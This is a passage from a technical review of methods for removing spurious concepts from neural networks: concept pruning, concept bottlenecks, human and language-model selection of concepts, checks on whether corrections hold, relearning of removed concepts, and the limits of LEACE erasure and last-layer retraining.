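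In image generators, finding the neurons is easier because the user can include a concept in the prompt or leave it out. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, use this to remove unsafe or copyrighted content. According to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), their method compares how much individual weights contribute with and without the concept in the prompt to select which weights to prune. Someone correcting a classifier would have to edit the photographs to make the same comparison for a watermark.

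### Correcting an imitation of the network

CBM-HNMU starts by finding classes that the network often confuses, such as sword lilies and bougainvilleas. GPT-3.5 writes a list of concepts for the dataset. A tool called CRAFT extracts image patches that represent the network's visual concepts, and CLIP scores how well the patches match each phrase on the list. CBM-HNMU then trains a linear layer on these scores to reproduce the network's outputs for the confused classes.

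The program looks for concepts that count against the right class or in favour of a wrong prediction. Because the bottleneck is linear, its two measures of harm reduce to

harm to the right class = −*s*² × (weight for the right class)

support for the wrong class = *s*² × (weight for the wrong class)

where *s* is the concept's score. Suppose a concept scores 2 on a sword lily, with weights of −0.5 for "sword lily" and 0.3 for "bougainvillea", which the bottleneck wrongly predicts. The two values are 2 and 1.2. The program adds up such values over the validation images and sets the most harmful weights for each class to zero.

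To transfer the correction, it trains the original network towards a mixture of old and new answers. Suppose the network gives a sword lily probabilities of 0.3 for "sword lily", 0.5 for "bougainvillea" and 0.2 for all other classes together. If the corrected bottleneck divides the two confused classes 75 to 25, the new targets are 0.6 and 0.2, and the other classes keep their 0.2. (The actual method also smooths the probabilities.)

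No person takes part in the correction. Xiong and colleagues asked thirty paid non-experts to judge the concepts afterwards, and these raters generally agreed that the two confused classes shared the concepts. They also rated the deleted concepts as about equally typical of the right class and the wrong one, so deleting them probably removed some valid evidence.

The program can miss a spurious concept. If every validation image of a carton had a watermark and no other image did, the watermark would cause no errors, so deleting it would not correct any. A person looking at heatmaps could still object to it.

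### Small gains, partly without the right concepts

Xiong and colleagues tested three networks on five datasets of flowers, birds, aircraft and everyday objects, and three more on the first three of these. Accuracy rose in every case, by about one point on average for each network. The largest gain, on CIFAR-10, was from 80.92% to 83.56%. These were ordinary test sets, so the gains don't show whether the method removes spurious concepts.

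For two of the networks, the researchers also deleted random concepts and transferred the result in the same way.

| Accuracy | Original | Random concepts deleted | Chosen concepts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
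| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Deleting random concepts raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average, and deleting the concepts the program chose raised it by 0.72. About two fifths of the gain therefore didn't depend on choosing the right concepts. Some of that portion may come from the transfer itself, which trains the network on validation images it hadn't trained on. A transfer with no deletions would show how much the transfer contributes, but Xiong and colleagues don't report one.

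Further evidence comes from a third network, GCViT. The method corrected 51 of its errors on the flower test set, but 23 of them didn't involve any of the classes whose concepts it had edited.

### What remains in the final network

CNP permanently removes filters, leaving a much smaller network. CBM-HNMU keeps every neuron and slightly changes the weights. It trains the network to give the corrected answers but doesn't constrain what evidence the network uses, so the network can still represent and use the deleted concept. Unlike a post-hoc bottleneck, neither method gives users a list of concept weights that they could check or edit again.

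In return, the network's predictions don't have to pass through a bottleneck. On the bird dataset, a post-hoc bottleneck reduced NFResNet50's accuracy from 62.41% to 58.20%, while CBM-HNMU raised it to 62.67%.

CNP's four subspaces add up exactly to the original activations, so splitting the activations this way doesn't change the network's predictions. CBM-HNMU's bottleneck is a separate model, and its predictions may differ from the network's. For ViT-Small on flowers, the bottleneck's accuracy was 80.10%, compared with the network's 97.24%. Deleting concepts raised the bottleneck's accuracy by 0.18 points, but the network's accuracy rose by 0.96 points after the transfer, so the bottleneck's improvement alone can't explain most of that gain.

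A bottleneck that gives the same answers as the original network may compute them differently. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) demonstrated this with an explanation that combined a classifier's exact concept directions with random importance values. It agreed with the classifier's top answer 97.5% of the time, but its probabilities had an error of 0.862 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations from CRAFT, the tool that CBM-HNMU uses, agreed 90.6% of the time and had an error of 0.878. CBM-HNMU fits its own linear layer to CRAFT's patches, so its error could be smaller.

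A concept's score may also measure something other than what its name describes. When Schmalwasser and colleagues used CLIP to label concepts in artificial pictures, the trained concept scores were right in only 56% of cases, although the classifier was 99% accurate. CLIP's errors were systematic, so training reproduced them. Randomly changing a quarter of the correct labels did little harm because those errors cancelled out. In one of Xiong and colleagues' main examples, the program deleted "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" from "sword lily". Sword lilies don't have a spadix, the fleshy spike of plants such as the arum, so the score must have measured something else.

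The imitation's approximation error and the gain in accuracy stayed fairly stable when Xiong and colleagues edited less than a quarter of the classes, but both became much worse when they edited all of them.

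## Who chooses what to remove, and how good the choices are

In CBM-HNMU, a program chooses which concepts to delete, but most of the other methods depend on a person's judgement. The people in the main studies had different backgrounds, saw different material and had to judge very different amounts of it.

| | Who chose | What they saw | Votes or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | Crowd workers, ten per neuron | A word cloud for each neuron | 300 answers for 30 neurons |
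| CRAYON-Pruning | Crowd workers, one per patch | Three image patches per neuron | 2,060 answers for 2,048 neurons (Waterbirds) |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers | Names of one class's ten strongest concepts | 34.3 seconds per classifier |
| CBDebug | Six computer science graduate students | Names of the concepts in use, or ten patches per concept | Two students per model, with about 10–30 names or 100–200 sets of patches |
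| SHIFT | The researchers themselves | Texts that activate each feature, and words it makes more likely | 67 features (Pythia) or 46 (Gemma) |

None of these groups consisted of domain experts, such as ornithologists correcting a bird classifier. Enouen and Galhotra present CBDebug as a tool for domain experts, but their study used students instead. This mattered little for the tasks in the table, since telling a bird from a lake requires no expertise.

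The table can't show which group chooses best, because the studies also used different networks, tasks and questions. Instructions may matter as much as expertise. FIND's single annotator removed more bias than the crowd by following a stricter rule. Enouen and Galhotra told their students that the list of concept names included some potentially spurious ones.

Whether people see image patches or only names may also affect what they choose to remove. On the MetaShift task, two students who judged the same part-prototype network from image patches agreed 82.4% of the time on average. They agreed 44.8% of the time for the bottleneck, where they saw only names. The two models used different concepts, which could also explain the difference.

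### What human judgement costs

*Salient ImageNet* covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 crowd workers judged the five most important neurons for each of the other 768 classes. They saw a visualisation of each neuron next to a description of the class and decided whether the neuron showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If a majority chose either of the last two, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

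The workers completed 19,200 tasks, about 140 each, with five tasks for each of the 3,840 pairs. At $0.10 per task and an average of $8 an hour, this comes to $1,920 and 240 hours of work. They found 468 spurious pairs, or one for about every 41 answers.

People take longer to answer open questions about what a feature detects. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants worked out what two sparse autoencoder features detected, then predicted how strongly each would respond to images. One feature detected leafless branches and the other water, both of which could be spurious concepts in a bird classifier. Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the two features together. At that rate, one person would need about 14 hours to go through the 67 features in SHIFT's biography circuit.

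*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a crowd study that tested written explanations of neurons. Choosing more carefully which images the raters saw cut the labelling cost about thirtyfold. Together with the study's other methods, this reduced the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

### Language models as choosers

Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judge the concepts in their post-hoc bottlenecks. Its instructions defined a spurious concept as one that isn't a physical part or property of the object and may predict the label only because of bias in the data. The students had judged the same bottlenecks, so their choices can be compared directly with GPT-3.5-turbo's. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

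| | Students | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, removal only | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds, CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |
| MetaShift, removal only | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 79.6 ± 12.7 |
| MetaShift, CBDebug | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |

With CBDebug's retraining, the language model's choices worked about as well as the students'. The model chose more concepts on average, which may explain why removing them without retraining cut the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds to almost zero. Retraining can compensate for removing too many concepts if enough useful ones remain.

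The language model also made it practical to test two more datasets. On CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender was the spurious concept. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Random guessing would get 50% in every group, so the corrected model was still barely better than chance in its worst group. Weighting the images without altering them gave higher accuracy both in the worst group (53.3%) and on average (73.9%).

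Before the correction, the strongest concepts for dark hair included "male face" and "building". Afterwards, they included "dark color", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house", which GPT-3.5-turbo should have rejected under its instructions. A second round of judgements might have caught them.

The other dataset contained photographs of skin lesions, with spurious concepts such as rulers and ink marks. The probability that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 39.3% to 58.0% (chance would give 50%). The result varied by 11.6 points between models, and no dermatologist checked the choices.

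In the automatic version of SHIFT, Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, they gave it the five texts that activated the feature most and the five words that the feature promoted most. Claude then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or profession.

The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions where the model disagreed with them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

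κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two judges agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The language model's κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate agreement. Agreement on new features could be lower if the researchers measured it on the same examples they had used to adjust the instructions.

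The language model tended to give related features a score of 0. This mistake is harmful when the concept is profession, because the program ablates features that seem unrelated to profession. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted any feature with a score of 1 or more as related.

Filtering the features this way hardly changed which autoencoders did well on the benchmark, and scores before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.81. This supports skipping the language model when comparing autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the model's individual choices were right. A filter that made the same mistakes for every autoencoder could also produce a high correlation.

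### When there are too many targets to read

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, used a language model because they had 4,096 targets. They edited CLIP's attention heads, which move information between different parts of an image. A technique called singular value decomposition splits each head's weights into 64 patterns. Leaving aside how much attention each part of the image gets, the head's output for an input *x* is

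output = σ₁(*x*·*u*₁)*v*₁ + σ₂(*x*·*u*₂)*v*₂ + …

Each pattern reads the input along a direction *u* and writes to a direction *v*, called a singular vector, with strength σ. If σ is 3 and the input scores 2 along *u*, the pattern adds 6 units of *v*. Setting σ to zero permanently removes the pattern and leaves the head's other patterns unchanged. The last four layers have 16 heads each, and each head has 64 patterns, which gives 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 patterns.

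A program described each vector with five phrases from ConceptNet that together approximate it. One vector's phrases included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how closely each vector's phrases related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers removed every vector that scored 3 or more and tested CLIP on Waterbirds without training on the task.

| | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
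|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random patterns removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Patterns chosen by GPT-5-mini removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that GPT-5-mini's choices mattered, and none of the gain came from retraining. But the researchers had told GPT-5-mini to look for backgrounds and locations, while GPT-3.5-turbo had only a general definition of a spurious concept. The test therefore shows that a language model can find a known problem among thousands of targets, but it doesn't show that the model can discover an unknown one.

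A similar procedure achieved much less with unsafe content. It was meant to make CLIP return safe images even for unsafe captions. The right safe image appeared among the top ten results 29.3% of the time before the edit and 29.5% after it. When unsafe images were used to search for captions, the figure rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3% on these two tests, though it started from a different version of CLIP.

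### Experts and lay people with concept-based models

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) had twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnose ten skin photographs with help from a concept bottleneck model. In a second study, 104 lay people played blackjack while a similar model suggested moves. Participants could change the concept scores for the current case, but couldn't permanently remove a concept.

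Blackjack players who changed the model's concept scores agreed with its first suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its final one 83.3% of the time. This rise was statistically significant, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Accuracy did improve when players saw the scores but could not change them, from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one.

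Only seven of the clinicians changed any scores. They were right 78.6% of the time, and the others were right 78.0% of the time. Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they made changes, compared with 81.8% on the rest. The model was right on 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues suggest that making changes helped clinicians trust it to the right degree. Clinicians may instead have made changes when they already doubted the diagnosis.

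The participants' changes usually made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weights concepts differently than people do. A person can therefore recognise a concept correctly and still misjudge how changing it will affect the model's answer.

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a system that translates a small neural network into a decision tree that users can edit, with rules such as "if the house is older than 40 years". When a user edits the tree, CoExplain converts it back into a network. It can then use training data to improve the thresholds or rearrange the rules, while keeping them close to what the user wrote.

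The study had 43 participants, all from one university, who worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers trained the network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline learned from another part, so that the participants' knowledge would conflict with what the network had learned. One group could only read the tree, another edited it by hand, and the third used CoExplain.

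| | Read only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the network's answer, heart disease | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Network's accuracy on data like its training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Network's accuracy on data like the guideline's | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time per task, minutes | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Editing helped people understand the network, partly because they had written its rules. It also made the network less accurate on its original data. It appeared to make the network more accurate on the guideline's data, but the overall effect of tool type on that accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Whether such an edit corrects the network depends on which data better represent the cases it will handle. The trees had at most 16 endpoints and used four or five familiar attributes, such as age, so the results may not apply to hundreds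 of neurons or concepts.

### How choosers go wrong

A chooser who can give only one answer about a neuron or feature with two meanings will often keep it, as FIND's crowd did with neurons related to both nursing and women. Karvonen and colleagues ask for a separate rating of each meaning, which reveals the mixture, but someone still has to decide what to do with it. Under their rule, a feature that scores 4 for gender and 1 for profession would count as related to profession and stay in the model.

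Gentile and colleagues' cut-off has the opposite tendency, because it removes anything even moderately related to backgrounds. One of their vectors combines "winterwear" with "barren trees in winter". Removing it would not harm a bird classifier, but it could harm a model that also has to recognise coats.

People also reject valid evidence that looks wrong to them. In a preliminary study by Chen and colleagues, most of the 14 participants preferred their own rules to the guideline, although the guideline was more accurate. One said that focusing on accuracy made her use less logic. In the main study, a participant objected to a rule that predicted a lower price for houses with more bedrooms. The rule could be right, because more bedrooms in the same floor area means smaller rooms. A user who deletes "coaster brake" from the class "cup" makes the same kind of mistake.

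Even a perfect judge can reject only the cues that the method displays. Gentile and colleagues' procedure covers only attention heads in the last four layers, so GPT-5-mini couldn't reject background information in CLIP's other layers. SHIFT's researchers couldn't inspect the autoencoders' errors, and CBDebug's students judged only the concepts that the model was already using. Showing more targets would reduce this problem, but it would also add work and chances to make the other mistakes.

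### Neurons and concepts from the same network

A literature search found no study in which the same people chose neurons and concepts to remove from the same network. The closest studies asked people to interpret both without editing either. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, raters found features clearer than neurons from the same model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. In an automated test on 100 of each, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations and used them to predict activations, and its predictions were more accurate for the features.

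*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tests how well people understand image models, but it uses only autoencoder features and leaves out neurons because polysemantic neurons would complicate the analysis. A direct comparison of neurons and concepts would have to give people equal time with each and let them remove as many of each as they wanted.

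## How corrections are checked, and whether removed concepts return

Even if people remove the right parts, the edited network may get the same information from somewhere else. Researchers use six main checks to test whether a correction worked. Most require labels for the spurious concept, such as labels recording the background of every test picture, and someone who has just discovered the problem may not have them.

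| Check | What a good result shows | What it can miss | Needs labels for the spurious concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data that break the correlation | The network relies less on this concept | Reliance on other spurious concepts | Yes, or specially made examples |
| Removing equally many random parts | The choice of parts mattered | The random parts may have been unimportant | Yes, to measure the effect |
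| Extra training without removal | Training alone didn't cause the gain | Removing other parts might have worked as well | Yes, to measure the effect |
| Oracle comparison | How much improvement is possible | Why the correction falls short | Yes |
| Renewed inspection | What the edited network now responds to | Parts not on display, misleading names | No |
| Probe for leftover information | Whether one type of classifier can still detect the concept | Information that needs another type of classifier | Yes |

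The first check needs test pictures with a misleading background, because a network that relies on the background can still score well when the background is removed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds without correcting it. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test pictures and 93.7% with the same birds on plain grey. A network trained without any pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94.0%.

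Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods for handling spurious correlations use group labels to choose their settings before the final test, even methods that don't train on those labels. Published results may therefore be better than a user without labels could achieve.

Random removal is a fair control only if it does about as much damage as the real removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a stricter random control for attention heads. The researchers were looking for the backup heads that take over when three particular heads are missing. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and damage. Removing the real set identified the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while removing the matched sets scored 0.40. The result therefore depended on which heads were missing rather than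 on the amount of damage.

### A removed input and its replacement

A small linear classifier shows how refitting can undo a correction. Suppose it has three inputs: beak, water and reeds. Each is +1 if it suggests a waterbird and −1 if it suggests a landbird. Only the beak is valid evidence, but some pictures show it badly. The training set contains 100 birds of each class:

| Inputs that suggest the right class | Pictures per class |
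|---|---|
| All three | 83 |
| Water and reeds, but not beak | 10 |
| Beak only | 5 |
| Beak and water | 1 |
| Beak and reeds | 1 |

Least squares chooses the weights that bring the scores closest to +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. A positive score means "waterbird".

| | Beak weight | Water weight | Reeds weight | Score for a waterbird on dry land | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
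| Original | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.325 | −0.291 (wrong) | 95% |
| Water removed | 0.359 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.034 | 90% |
| Water removed, then refitted | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | −0.250 (wrong) | 94% |
| Water and reeds removed, then refitted | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 90% |

Removing the water concept corrects the classification of the waterbird on dry land. Refitting on the same data then nearly doubles the weight on reeds, which brings the total weight on the background back to 96% of its original value, and the mistake returns. The weight shifts to reeds because they indicate the wrong class in fewer pictures than the beak does (six per class, compared with ten).

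Training accuracy rises from 90% to 94% during the refit, so a user with only biased data would think refitting had improved the classifier. The user could find the problem by inspecting the weights again, just as the concept lists showed that CBDebug's bottlenecks had replaced "lake" with "water". In a deep network, the replacement may be spread over parts that nobody inspects.

### Relearning in language models

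In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested how quickly a network recovers from pruning. They trained three small language models to find names of people, locations and organisations in text, then tried to remove the concept of location names. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task. The table gives F1 for all types of name, averaged over three runs.

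| | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT could hardly do the task after pruning but recovered almost completely in two passes. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the location neurons, so the ranking probably didn't find the neurons that mattered most. Lo and colleagues report no random control for DistilBERT, and removing half of a network's neurons could severely damage it whichever ones they are.

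After retraining, the concept shifted toward earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the share of location neurons in the last layer (layer 6) fell from 22.1%, the highest of any layer, to 9.0%. Layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%, making it the new highest. In GPT-2, location neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers. The shift in DistilGPT2 is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting figures for the last layer's original share, 25.8% and 7.0%.

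These shares don't measure how much of the concept returned. Lo and colleagues rank each neuron against the others in the same model, so some neurons always rank highest, even if all of them respond weakly. The recovery in F1 is better evidence that the model had relearned the concept.

Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron initially responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two passes its top words included "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight they included both old and new words, such as "Bronze" and "Maltese". A second round of pruning could be harder if the concept has moved into neurons that also respond to other concepts.

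Location names were part of the task, so retraining directly rewarded the model for relearning them, much as biased data reward a model for using a spurious concept. Relearning was less of a risk with FIND and SHIFT because they retrained only the final layer. Concept-aware Network Pruning retrained more of the network, which may be why it failed on crates and packets.

### Later evidence on recovery

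Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied how GPT-2-small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right answer is "Rebecca". They fine-tuned the model on wrong answers, either a random name or "Mark", and found that this mainly disrupted the attention heads that normally do the task. After a few passes through correct examples, the original mechanism returned. But they had corrupted the heads instead of deleting them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network can rebuild a mechanism that has been removed.

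Removed concepts can return when an image generator is fine-tuned, even on pictures that don't contain them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to remove 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. With the ESD method, a face detector recognised the removed celebrities in 14.4% of generated portraits before fine-tuning and 95.0% afterwards. With EraseDiff, the figure rose from 0% to 69.3%.

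UCE, which calculates its edit directly instead of training, was much more stable, with its rate rising only from 0.1% to 0.4%. However, *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning meant to bring concepts back worked on both ESD and UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear generator, some recovery is inevitable if fine-tuning changes directions that overlap with those of the removed concept.

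A network can recover some of a removed behaviour without further training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes self-repair, in which later parts of a network respond differently when an earlier part is missing, so the behaviour partly survives. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. If an edit weakens the prediction, the head suppresses it less. Testing a network immediately after pruning can therefore underestimate how much the pruned part contributed.

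### Concepts hidden in other concepts' scores

A concept bottleneck model can still use a deleted concept, such as the background, if another concept's score, such as "beak", also reveals it. This is called leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) report in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the final layer on concept probabilities instead of true concept labels improves its predictions but makes the concept scores less accurate and corrections to them less effective. They say leakage occurs when the list of concepts doesn't contain enough information to predict the label, or when the part of the model that scores the concepts is too simple.

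*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that must tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", in pictures that contain neither digit. Correct yes-or-no labels would all be "no" and therefore useless, but small differences in the predicted probabilities can still reveal whether a digit is odd or even, a problem called leakage. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes these differences, but according to the paper, leakage may occur with any type of score.

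*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by selecting the concepts whose true values have the weakest correlation with the label. It trains one linear classifier on the model's scores for these concepts and another on their true values, then calculates

gap = F1 with the model's scores − F1 with the true values

If the results are 0.80 and 0.55, the gap of 0.25 means the scores contain information that the concepts themselves don't. The test requires true concept labels, which many newer bottlenecks are designed to work without.

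### The limits of linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a form of erasure with a mathematical guarantee. Given activations and labels for a concept, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then projects out the directions in which the groups' averages differ and reverses the rescaling. The formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

where μ is the average activation, *W* does the rescaling, *W*⁺ reverses it, and *P* keeps only the directions to be removed. Afterwards, every group has the same average. This is equivalent to saying that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change.

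The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an activation is 0 for pictures of land and either −1 or +1, equally often, for pictures of water. Both averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the activation reveals the background perfectly. The later layers of a deep network are nonlinear and could recover the background in a similar way.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested this on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They measured how often a probe ranked a picture with the erased attribute above one without it.

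| Probe after LEACE | Score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The first score follows from the mathematics, so it isn't evidence that the concept is gone. A useful check needs new data and at least one nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe also needs a control, because a flexible classifier can learn a lot by itself. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a control that trains the same probe on random labels. A probe that finds leftover information doesn't prove that the network uses it. In BERT, linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers, but erasing that information with LEACE did the most damage in layer 11.

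When a concept predicts the label, LEACE can also create the opposite bias. Suppose a score is 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, whatever the background. Its average in the Waterbirds training set would be 1,057/1,241 = 0.85 on water and 56/3,554 = 0.02 on land. The averages differ because most waterbirds are on water. One way to make them equal is to subtract about 0.84 from the score of every picture with water. A waterbird on water would then score 0.16, closer to a landbird on land (0) than to a waterbird on land (1).

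He and colleagues found this effect in chest X-rays. The models detected collapsed lungs, and the spurious concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. After LEACE, a linear classifier was worse at detecting treated cases than untreated ones. Its score for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still detected the tube with a score of 0.771.

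They also proved that an edit can't make the averages equal both overall and within each diagnosis unless it removes all the linear evidence for the diagnosis. Their version, TC-LEACE, equalises them only within each diagnosis. It kept the diagnostic score at 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as before (0.767). It needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis.

Refitting a classifier after LEACE can restore bias. On Bias in Bios, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, then rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the linear classifier to the erased activations. This is probably because the average activation no longer differed by gender overall, but gender could still be linearly detectable within an occupation.

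The guarantee covers only the activations used to calculate the edit, so training earlier layers could weaken it further. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained with erasure in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

### Gains from retraining the last layer

A network can improve greatly without losing any neurons or concepts. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the last layer of a trained network, fitting the new one on a small set of pictures in which every combination of class and spurious concept was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The networks had already learned to recognise birds and hair colour but gave too much weight to backgrounds and gender.

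Many pruning methods also refit the last layer, which could account for some of their gains. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied how common exceptions were in the original training data and in the refitting data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting clearly helped only when exceptions were more common in the refitting data than in the original data, and it did harm when they were less common.

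The second set can be better balanced without the researchers intending it. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted the last layer on validation pictures with equal numbers from each class but no background labels. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each, so bird type and background are already almost uncorrelated. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.6%, about the same as with background labels (92.4%). On CelebA, where the validation set has the same bias as the training set, worst-group accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 87.0% when the researchers balanced the groups.

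Refitting is therefore unlikely to explain the gains of FIND and SHIFT, which used the original biased data. It is a more plausible explanation when a method uses validation data or balances the classes, as NeuronTune did.

To separate the effects of pruning and refitting, researchers could make four versions of the same network: unchanged, refitted only, pruned only, and both pruned and refitted. Both refits would need the same data, settings and amount of tuning. The difference between the pruned and refitted version and the refitted-only one would measure what pruning adds. To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, researchers could make a fifth version by removing random neurons whose removal does equal damage before the refit, then refitting the network.
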